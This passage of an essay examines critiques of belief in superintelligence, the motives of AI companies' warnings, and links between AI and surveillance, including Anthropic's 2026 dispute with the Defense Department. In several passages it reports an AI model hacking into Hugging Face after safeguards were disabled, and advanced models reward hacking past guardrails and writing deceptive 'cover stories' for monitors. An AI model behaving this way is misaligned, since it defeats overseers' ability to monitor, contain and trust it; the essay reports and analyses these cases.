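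Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion doesn't depend on superintelligence being impossible. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, its harms will resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic measures against a superintelligent machine will make those harms worse. They prefer resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb damage from many sources, and would want it whether the damage came from a runaway machine or from people using an ordinary one.

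## Can the idea be judged by who believes it and who profits?

Cegłowski expects some listeners to find the case for superintelligence convincing even after his objections. For them he has a second set of arguments, about the people who make the case, not the case itself. In the story he uses to introduce these, people in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. You could take the inside view, asking how they know and examining their answers. Even if you found no flaw after an hour, on the outside view you would still notice the beads, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison, and conclude that you were dealing with a cult.

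Cegłowski has a personal reason for trusting this second judgement. In his twenties he used to drive home at night listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade. The blogger Scott Alexander used to read cranks' alternative histories, and each convinced him while he was reading it, although they contradicted one another. He decided that he shouldn't trust his own judgement of such arguments, an attitude he calls "epistemic learned helplessness". Cegłowski says that many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue anyone, but he doesn't think this makes them right.

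### The charges against believers

Cegłowski's charge of grandiosity concerns arithmetic about future lives. Bostrom once pictured the happiness of each future life as a single teardrop, and calculated that the tears would go on filling the oceans for longer than anyone can imagine. Numbers this large can be used to justify almost anything. If a trillion trillion people might live in the future, then on paper a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives, over a hundred times the number of people now alive, and fighting malaria looks unimportant by comparison. Cegłowski says that people under communism heard the same reasoning, that the authorities had to fix the world before anyone could have basic comforts. He saw his own rich industry doing nothing for the poor of California.

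Gray replies that pivotal times do happen, such as the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and that enough evidence should persuade people they are living in another. This doesn't answer the complaint about multiplication, but that complaint mostly doesn't apply to the warnings of 2026, because their probabilities aren't tiny. If Hubinger's figure of 10% were right, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be about 800 million, which is alarming even without counting future lives. The weak point is now the 10% figure, which Ball thinks Hubinger had no basis for.

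Believing that the stakes are this high also makes people feel important. Cegłowski says that if a machine is going to take over the world, clever people have an excuse to take it over first, and that the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman. He quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who told President Obama that many of the young men building AI hoped it would spare them "all the messy stuff like politics and society".

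Cegłowski considers "AI cosplay", as he calls it, the most harmful effect of belief in superintelligence. Bostrom's book lists six skills that a machine would need to take over the world, including hacking and social manipulation, and believers in Silicon Valley seem to Cegłowski to be working through the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, who he said was reinventing cities and doing secret political work to swing the 2016 election. Cegłowski compares such people to nine-year-olds camping in the back garden who mistake the shadows from their own torches for a monster.

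Gray agrees that nobody should treat people as pawns, but doubts that those who worry about AI do so more than other programmers. He adds that nobody should set the nuclear security budget based on their opinion of the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good answer if the charge of cosplay is meant to show that superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't address the charge as a complaint about power. Altman went on to run OpenAI, and if its machines are as dangerous as he now says, his character matters much more than it did in 2016.

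### A religion with a machine for a god

Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence a clever form of religion, because even committed atheists can join by imagining that they will build a God. In this account, the machine is omnipotent and omniscient, and it is either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how carefully the programmers worked. Believers must act now, and they need money. In a note to the talk, Cegłowski counts four routes to immortality: medical nanotechnology, scanning brains into computers, reconstructing the dead from other people's memories, and, if the world is already a simulation, restoring everyone from a backup.

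Other critics have since made the comparison with religion. Lindsay (2025) announces that "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, whose title refers to the theology of the end of the world. He is suspicious of the excitement, though, and observes that definitions of AGI range from software that does economically useful thinking to a new form of life. Lennard finds "theological overtones" in the story that humanity is approaching either destruction or salvation.

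Gray answers that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that telling them apart requires examining the arguments and the results. Some features on Cegłowski's list are weaker evidence than others. Urgency and fundraising are as typical of a cancer charity as of a church. A promise of eternal life is more distinctive and is a fair reason to suspect wishful thinking. But wishful thinking would explain a belief that AI will make everyone immortal much better than a belief that it will kill everyone.

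Gebru also explains the fear in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). She told the podcast's host, Gil Duran, that it reminds her of billionaires' worries about bunkers and the end of money, and that they are so privileged they can't think of anything else that might attack them. This might be true of some billionaires, but it doesn't fit a 27-year-old researcher who gives up his job, or the academics who have never had that kind of wealth.

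### TESCREAL

Cegłowski complains that anyone who accepts AI risk must also adopt "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs", from uploaded minds to the conquest of the galaxy. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres later developed this sort of complaint into a historical thesis. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they see as one bundle. Four of them (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism) look forward to technology that will transform human beings. The others are rationalism, here meaning a largely online movement devoted to better reasoning; effective altruism, which looks for ways to do the most good; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

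Gebru and Torres explained at a live event, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the acronym began as a convenience. One person might have ties to several of the movements, as Bostrom did, and listing them for every name would have made their paper unmanageable. Gebru said she was mainly interested in eugenics and how it influences both the desire to create AGI and people's expectations of it. She and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics and retains some of its attitudes. Some of the historical links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

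Gray had answered Cegłowski's version several years before the acronym existed. He wrote that beliefs often cluster because they follow from similar principles, but they remain separate beliefs. Someone can think it important to align AI with human values and also think that colonising the galaxy would be a waste of effort. An idea's origins are also an unreliable guide to whether it is true. People still use the statistical idea of correlation, even though Francis Galton, who developed it, also coined the word "eugenics".

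An idea's origins matter more when judging values than when judging facts. If the people designing a future for everyone inherited their idea of a better human being from eugenicists, everyone else has good reason to ask who chose that future. But this is mainly an objection to building AGI, and the most worried members of the AI safety community don't want anybody to build it either. Even if the TESCREAL thesis is entirely correct as history, that would not make a superintelligent machine any less dangerous.

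### When appearances are evidence

Gray accepts that when an idea looks weird or crankish, this is some evidence against it, but he says a good argument "screens off" such evidence. The robes were useful only for guessing how good the visitors' reasons would be, so a listener who has heard the reasons, and knows exactly how strong they are, learns nothing more from the robes.

Gray also complains that outside-view objections work as well against true claims as against false ones. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have objected that hardly anyone in history could credibly say the same, and the sceptic would have been wrong.

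The argument about screening off works for a listener who can tell how strong an argument is, and Cegłowski admits he can't. Suppose a thousand groups each predict that the world is about to be transformed, and one of them is right. A listener who believes the true prediction and 5% of the false ones will believe about 51 groups, each with a 2% chance of being right. A better judge, who believes the true prediction and only one in a thousand of the false ones, will believe about two groups, each with an even chance. An easily persuaded person should therefore give much more weight to what the believers are like than a careful judge needs to.

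Gray's two examples fit this account better than he suggests. It was reasonable at first to think the Wright brothers would probably fail, because nearly everyone who had made such claims was wrong. Then the aeroplane flew, which was strong enough evidence to overcome any initial doubt. Gray replies that people can't always wait for such proof. Where experiments carry little risk, failing to foresee any first success does little harm, but where they are dangerous, the same habit could be fatal. This is a good argument for taking precautions against an improbable danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is more likely.

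The result also depends on whom one compares the believers with. Cegłowski compared them with cults, while in 2017 Gray pointed to ten well-known computer scientists who took the concern seriously. He listed four under companies and six under universities or research institutes, though one of the six, Hinton, also worked for Google at the time. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", viewers had to decide whether to trust a Nobel laureate, which is also a judgement from the outside.

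In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October, Philip Ball complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. In September he had criticised pundits, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who defer to experts like Hinton, and objected that the public doesn't hear about Hinton's claims on AI and consciousness, which exasperate cognitive scientists. Ball has a point, because expertise in neural networks isn't expertise in everything that AI might do to a society, but it is still relevant to judging how capable the networks may become.

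Appearances deserve the most weight when nobody can check a claim directly. That was true of almost everything people said about superintelligence in 2016, but outsiders can now check a good deal of it. Software verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people can know that a model broke into Hugging Face whatever they think of Anthropic's employees. Nobody can yet check the inference from incidents like that one to the death of everyone on Earth, so it is still fair to ask how the people who make that inference arrived at it.

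Cegłowski says that enthusiasts for AI risk give one another more credit for more outlandish ideas. A community that did this would end up full of people with extreme opinions, whether or not the opinions were true. Gray denies that the craziest ideas attract the most talent or funding, and observes that researchers engage more with Bostrom than with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects never to die. Neither Cegłowski nor Gray offers any measurements. Money could distort a community's opinions in the same way, and there is far more of it in AI in 2026 than when they were writing.

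### Who gains from the warnings

Ball suggested in September that alarm about AI might work as salesmanship, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful, and powerful technology sells. Serazio (2026) made the same case in Fortune a few weeks later, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Gebru thinks the grand language also conceals how badly the products work. She told Democracy Now! that executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they ought to be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

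Companies rarely advertise that their products might kill people, so the theory that fear attracts investment needs some evidence. Lennard, who suspects that the same people will profit from investment in AI and in AI safety, acknowledges that AI shares fell during the September warnings. A few days of falling prices can't show how the warnings will affect investment over several years, but a sales pitch should have raised share prices.

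A different problem with Gebru's account of the share sales is that no decision about shares could count against it if talk of doom can explain both selling them and refusing to sell them. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were already amplifying the rhetoric because they wanted to sell shares and win defence contracts, and then that they were using it "as an excuse not to IPO", that is, not to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

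Lennard also finds it suspicious that the executives issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Coxon's resignation is a simpler explanation for why the subject came up that week. It doesn't explain why three chief executives chose to join in, so Lennard's suspicion is more reasonable there. But according to Gebru, someone in the industry has issued a warning like this every few years, as in the open letters of 2015 and 2023, so some were bound to come at a convenient time.

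Influence over regulation is a more plausible reward. In December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, said the machines are always said to be close enough that "we must seemingly reorganize civilization around their arrival". Gebru thinks the talk of utopia and apocalypse contains a "coded message", which she paraphrased for Duran: the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. Someone who believes this will want the companies to be in charge.

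The companies have had access to people in power. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI that September. On the 29th, executives including Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Gebru says that the industry is lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold it liable under existing laws. Voluntary standards are roughly what her theory predicts, but they are also what one would expect from an administration that dislikes regulation. Only the record of legislation can show how much the warnings contributed.

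Ball's argument about blame is the best supported of these, because he can point to particular words. Many reports of the Hugging Face attack said an OpenAI model had "gone rogue", as if it were, in Ball's words, "some silicon serial killer". Amodei wrote about the agents as if they were a natural phenomenon such as a virus. An outside report commissioned by OpenAI described agents carrying out "workstreams" with "coordinators" and "recruiters", as though they worked in an office. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that nobody cast the companies as the investigators in charge, with standards of conduct to meet. Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time had they been paying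 attention.

Mitchell's account is a strong case against OpenAI but a weaker one against the warnings. A company can be to blame for failing to contain a system, and the system can still be dangerous. The account even supports the warnings, since it shows that a leading company can neglect basic precautions with a system that can break into another firm's computers. The language of rogue machines is objectionable because it excuses the company, but journalists could stop using it and remain just as concerned about what the models can do.

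### False, insincere or merely convenient

A warning can be false, insincere or useful to the person who gives it, and none of these implies the others. The visitors in robes who warn of a UFO are sincere and, as far as anyone can tell, gain nothing, but no UFO is coming. Someone who sells burglar alarms profits from warning about burglars, but burglars are real. The seller's warning can be true even if it is insincere, because he may privately think a street is safe and be mistaken. So evidence that executives benefit from talk of extinction shows only that their word isn't enough, and that other people should look for independent reasons to believe or disbelieve them.

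There is little evidence of outright insincerity. The concern is older than the companies. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI rather than climate change, and he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human but AI could. OpenAI was founded at the end of that year and Anthropic in 2021. Good and Bostrom had made the argument even earlier. Profit can't explain why people believed something before they had a product to sell, though it may well explain why the believers who later founded companies now get so much more attention than the others.

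Some people with no AI product to sell give the most extreme version of the warning. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a message that would be poor marketing for an AI company. They have other interests, since MIRI depends on the idea that the danger is real and they benefit from selling books. But these interests are much smaller than a share in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and they can't explain why academics with secure jobs agree.

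The best evidence about the companies' own staff comes from Mills's November 2026 report in Axios, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models they had built. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and in internal tests staff found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

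Mills's sources described two technical causes. The first is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for passing tests, and more capable models get better at reward hacking, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden this reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

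Mills's report is good evidence that the employees' fear is sincere, even though the sources are anonymous and a story about models too powerful to release makes a company sound impressive. The same employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who hoped only to raise the share price would be unlikely to say this to a reporter, or to propose ending the work that pays them. The report is also some evidence that the models are hard to control, because the staff have seen tests that outsiders haven't. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which nobody has observed. Mills adds that even the internal models haven't yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

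A sincere belief can still come from self-interest. Ball argues in Prospect that the technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else could understand, and that they now seem to believe it. If he is right, their sincerity is no reason to trust their judgement. His explanation fits the founders better than the employees in Mills's report, whose conclusions would cost them money and who think their bosses are complacent.

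Mills describes a proposal based on a claim that might be both true and very useful to the people who make it. Some insiders want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, which would sell outsiders only limited access through products. This could be sensible if the models are dangerous, but it would also leave a few firms with sole control of the world's most capable machines, much like the outcome predicted in Gebru's coded message. Someone can accept that the models are dangerous and still reject this proposal. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay its releases.

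The more sincerely executives believe their product could wipe out humanity, the harder it is to excuse them for building it. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, makes this objection. Executives usually reply that someone less careful would build it anyway. That might be true, but it is also what one would expect them to say if they wanted to carry on. One can ask why a private company should be allowed to take the risk without settling what its executives privately believe.

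Fight for the Future has campaigned for years against the use of AI in surveillance and war, so it would have good reason to object if talk of superintelligence drew attention away from those harms. Its director, Evan Greer, says in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say. But Greer agrees with them that the technology is dangerous, and wants strict regulation to hold the companies accountable for the harm they have already done and to prevent more.

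## How belief in superintelligence is said to encourage surveillance

Greer sees no conflict between fearing AI and campaigning against surveillance, but Cegłowski thought that belief in superintelligence made surveillance worse. Critics have given three accounts of how it could. The neglect claim is that the people who build surveillance systems worry about a future machine and overlook what they are building now. The reinforcement claim is that believers collect more data than they otherwise would because they think data will lead to AI. The justification claim is that fear of a catastrophe gives governments and companies a reason to watch people.

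Neglect would be the easiest of these to correct, since someone who has merely overlooked surveillance might start paying attention once they noticed it. An executive who collects data to build a better AI, or an official who watches people to prevent a disaster, has already thought about surveillance and decided it is worthwhile. Cegłowski makes the neglect and reinforcement claims in his talk. The justification claim draws mostly on a paper Bostrom published three years later.

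### Surveillance with AI

The best evidence that AI research contributes to surveillance comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues, Nature, 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers given at one long-running conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Five times as many papers contributed to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The researchers also closely read 100 randomly chosen papers and patents, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, such as their faces and limbs, what they did while shopping, or the homes and offices they occupied.

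Extracting data about people includes more than surveillance, since a driverless car has to detect pedestrians. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and a growing field produces more papers of every kind. But computer vision has many uses that don't involve people, including protein design and climate modeling, and the sample shows little sign of them.

The study also suggests a different explanation for neglect. Abeba Birhane told her university, Trinity College Dublin, that researchers in the field now use "object" as an umbrella term that often means people. Her co-author Myra Cheng said in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for the people it is used on. If Cheng is right, an engineer can overlook surveillance without having heard of superintelligence. The five institutions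 that produced the most surveillance research were Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, none of which exists to build a superintelligent machine. Bostrom's book is also an unlikely cause of the growth, because it came out in 2014, near the middle of the later decade.

Language models have made text easier to exploit as well. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could often infer a stranger's location, age or income from ordinary online posts that never stated them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could often match a pseudonymous account to a real person, a job that might take a human investigator hours. Neither technique requires collecting new data. People had already published the posts, and were protected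 because nobody had the time to read everything and put it together.

Governments have started to use AI in this way. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to have AI review foreign students' social media accounts to find apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could revoke. That June Joseph Cox reported for 404 Media that US immigration officers had a phone app that could identify a person from a photograph of their face. Both programmes served an openly announced immigration policy. The officials in charge wanted this surveillance, so it wasn't a problem they had neglected.

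Personal data can also end up with someone who had no part in collecting it. Character.AI let people talk to invented companions, often about things they would tell few others. After the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, its users' chats became an asset it could sell. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale of the chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to a court's approval. The sale would include user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. This is a dispute about privacy, and would become one about surveillance only if the buyer analysed the chats to predict or influence the people who wrote them. Belief in superintelligence has nothing to do with it, because the company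 kept the chats to run its service and then ran out of money.

### Data hunger

Under the title "Data Hunger", Cegłowski argued that belief in superintelligence encourages surveillance. In 2016 Google was launching Google Home, a speaker that listens for spoken commands. Cegłowski called such devices "Orwellian microphones" and expected companies to gather the recordings centrally and train neural networks on them. He said that anyone who thinks this is how to reach real AI will want as much data as possible, "in as raw a form as possible". Raw data matters because nobody knows in advance which details will be useful to a future algorithm, so it always seems safer to keep everything.

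Gray answered that this "seems unrelated to AI alignment". He agreed that AI developers want data and said they should prioritize getting it ethically instead of just quickly. But he asked how anyone's view of ethical data collection would shift if they changed their mind about whether smarter-than-human AI will exist, or how much work it will take to align it with human values.

Gray's question was rhetorical, but an example can answer it. Suppose a company could improve its speech recognition by keeping recordings from its customers' homes. The improvement would be worth $5 million a year, but the executives decide that the customers' privacy matters more. Then they come to believe that the recordings would add one chance in a thousand of building the first superintelligent machine, which they value at a trillion dollars. This adds a billion dollars to the recordings' expected value. The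 executives value privacy as much as before, but the recordings now outweigh it. Cegłowski disliked Bostrom's use of the same reasoning, which multiplies small chances by enormous stakes.

The calculation supports keeping the recordings only for people who expect the machine to be powerful and good for its owner. Someone who expects it to kill everyone should give it a negative value and delete the recordings. Cegłowski was attacking the belief that AI will be powerful, while Gray was mainly defending the belief that it will be dangerous, and these beliefs can lead a company to act in opposite ways. Gray is right to the extent that worrying about alignment doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to record people in their kitchens.

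But many people in the industry hold both beliefs and add a third, that the danger will be smaller if they build superintelligence first. They have as strong a motive to collect data as any optimist. The reinforcement claim therefore applies to executives who say that someone less careful would build it anyway, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build it.

In August 2025 Anthropic, whose leaders are among the most worried about AI in the industry, changed its consumer terms so that it could train models on the chats of users who didn't opt out, and keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) the company said the data would improve its models' skills, such as coding, and make its detection of harmful content more accurate. Cegłowski would have predicted roughly this, that a company founded on fear of AI would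 want more data and give safety as one of its reasons. One would also predict the change from competition alone, since OpenAI was already training on its consumers' chats by default.

Cegłowski was right that AI developers would want a lot of data but mostly wrong about what kind. The models that followed his talk learned chiefly from published writing, and an encyclopaedia was far more useful for building a chatbot than recordings from living rooms. Published writing contains plenty of personal information, and few of the writers had agreed to this use of it, but collecting it didn't require microphones in people's homes. Users' conversations with chatbots are closer to what he feared, and they become more valuable as developers run short of good public text they haven't used.

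Companies also had reasons to collect data long before they hoped to build superintelligence with it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, traces the practice to Google in the early 2000s, more than a decade before Bostrom's book. Under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, Google found that its records of what people searched for and clicked on, kept mainly to improve its search engine, could predict which advertisements they would respond to. This gave it a financial reason to collect more data. Advertising would have given Google a motive to sell a listening speaker in 2016 even if none of its executives had taken superintelligence seriously. Belief in superintelligence gave some companies, at most, a further reason to collect data that was already profitable.

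### Whether AI depends on surveillance

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, argues that surveillance came first and produced AI as we now have it. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she writes that the neural networks that amazed people in the early 2010s used methods that were mostly decades old. These methods began to work well because a few companies now had enough data and computing power, which they had acquired by building businesses on advertising and tracking users. The rest of the field then concentrated on methods that needed the same resources, which made researchers dependent on the companies and gave the companies a reason to keep tracking users.

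Whittaker told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in 2023 that using AI is also a form of surveillance. A camera meant to read the emotions of passers-by creates a record about each of them, and an employer or a police force may act on that record whether or not it is accurate. In 2025 she extended the argument to agents. To find a concert, book the tickets and tell your friends, an agent needs access to your browser, payment card, calendar and messages. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but it can't protect the message from a program that has permission to read the screen.

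Her argument about agents is the most convincing, because it follows from what an agent is for. The historical argument applies better to computing power than to data. OpenAI and Anthropic had no advertising business to draw on when they started, but they rented their computers from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins, however, learns from laboratory measurements and can be trained without tracking anyone. So AI as a whole doesn't depend on surveillance, though several of its most profitable uses do.

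El Louadi relies on Whittaker and Zuboff to argue that talk of superintelligence is a distraction, a claim he says both have also made. But Whittaker's account of how AI and surveillance developed together would be just as true if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. It describes what people may be distracted from but gives no evidence that they are distracted.

El Louadi also says that the public accepts present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse. He lists this among the "direct, observable consequences" of confusing observed risks with speculative ones, but cites no survey or decision showing that anyone accepted surveillance for that reason. Bostrom has described what such a trade-off could look like.

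### Watching everyone to prevent a catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Global Policy, 2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to caution.

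Nuclear weapons are his main example of that luck. They turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large organisation can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions there would be some, and a few would be enough to bring down civilisation.

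According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Leaving it might require policing good enough to stop almost every attack in advance, as well as effective global governance.

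To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and when it detects something suspicious, it alerts a "freedom officer", who decides what to do. Bostrom thinks falling costs would make something like this affordable.

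The mocking names suggest that Bostrom did not mean this as a proposal, though some readers have taken it as one. He wrote that he regarded the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it was false. He argued that, if true, it would give people a reason to favour mass surveillance and world government, but that other reasons might outweigh it, such as the danger of a permanent tyranny. He considered building the system but leaving it switched off until an emergency, and warned that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He also discussed designs that would let officials see only the information they needed, and only if several independent parties agreed.

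It is fair, then, to say that Bostrom made total surveillance a respectable subject, as something humanity might have to accept to survive, but not that he wants everyone to wear a camera. A government that wanted such a system for worse reasons could quote the first half of his argument and leave out the second. But those that expand surveillance have usually cited terrorism, crime or immigration, and these reasons have worked well enough that governments hardly need to cite technologies that could destroy civilization.

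*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is also mainly about dangers other than superintelligence. The panopticon it describes uses AI to watch for people who might cause a catastrophe with cheap weapons. Whether the argument extends to superintelligence depends on how much equipment it takes to build a dangerous machine. As long as that requires a huge data centre, inspectors can monitor buildings and chip sales and leave everyone else alone. If better methods ever made it possible on a home computer, preventing it would mean watching homes.

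In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to keep more than around eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Hardly anybody owns that many, so the rule would invade very few people's privacy today. However, the limit would have to fall as researchers learned to build powerful AI with less computing power. Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that acting early, while the equipment is still enormous, would avoid the need for more intrusive monitoring.

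Mild monitoring for safety is already routine. Judge Rita Lin described Anthropic's version in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the US Defense Department. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect, in real time, activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and they sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a more limited safeguard that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't interfere with what the model does.

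There are ordinary reasons for this difference, since no intelligence agency would let a supplier read its secrets. Still, Anthropic monitors ordinary customers more closely than it monitors the agencies with the greatest power to watch other people, and its restrictions on those agencies consisted of promises. Monitoring that companies justify as a guard against misuse may fall mainly on those who could do less damage.

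### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic is among the companies most worried about superintelligence, yet it spent much of 2026 in a fight with the US government, partly over surveillance. This is evidence against the claim that worrying about superintelligence makes people neglect surveillance.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov in March 2025 and in July awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and attack targets without human involvement. The Department raised no security objection to these terms at the time.

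That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might also treat Claude as essential, despite that label, and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

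Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that if any domestic mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". The research on inference and pseudonymous accounts suggests this fear is realistic.

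On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Amodei (2026) recalled in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that news of an agreement between the Pentagon and OpenAI came the same day. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March.

The Department had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic's brief explains, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model, leaving only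 its complaint that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

The other case went the opposite way. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, written that month, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the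 case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This evidence of what preoccupies Anthropic's leaders is hard to reconcile with the neglect claim. From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails with a senior defence official about the restrictions. In January he published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. The refusal also put revenue at risk. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. It could have appeared principled at less expense, which suggests that appearance was not its only motive.

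Amodei's reasons matter more here than his sincerity. He told the Department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". Because he expected machines to become very capable, he worried about records that the government could already buy. Cegłowski assumed that thinking about powerful AI would distract people from surveillance, but it made Amodei more worried about it.

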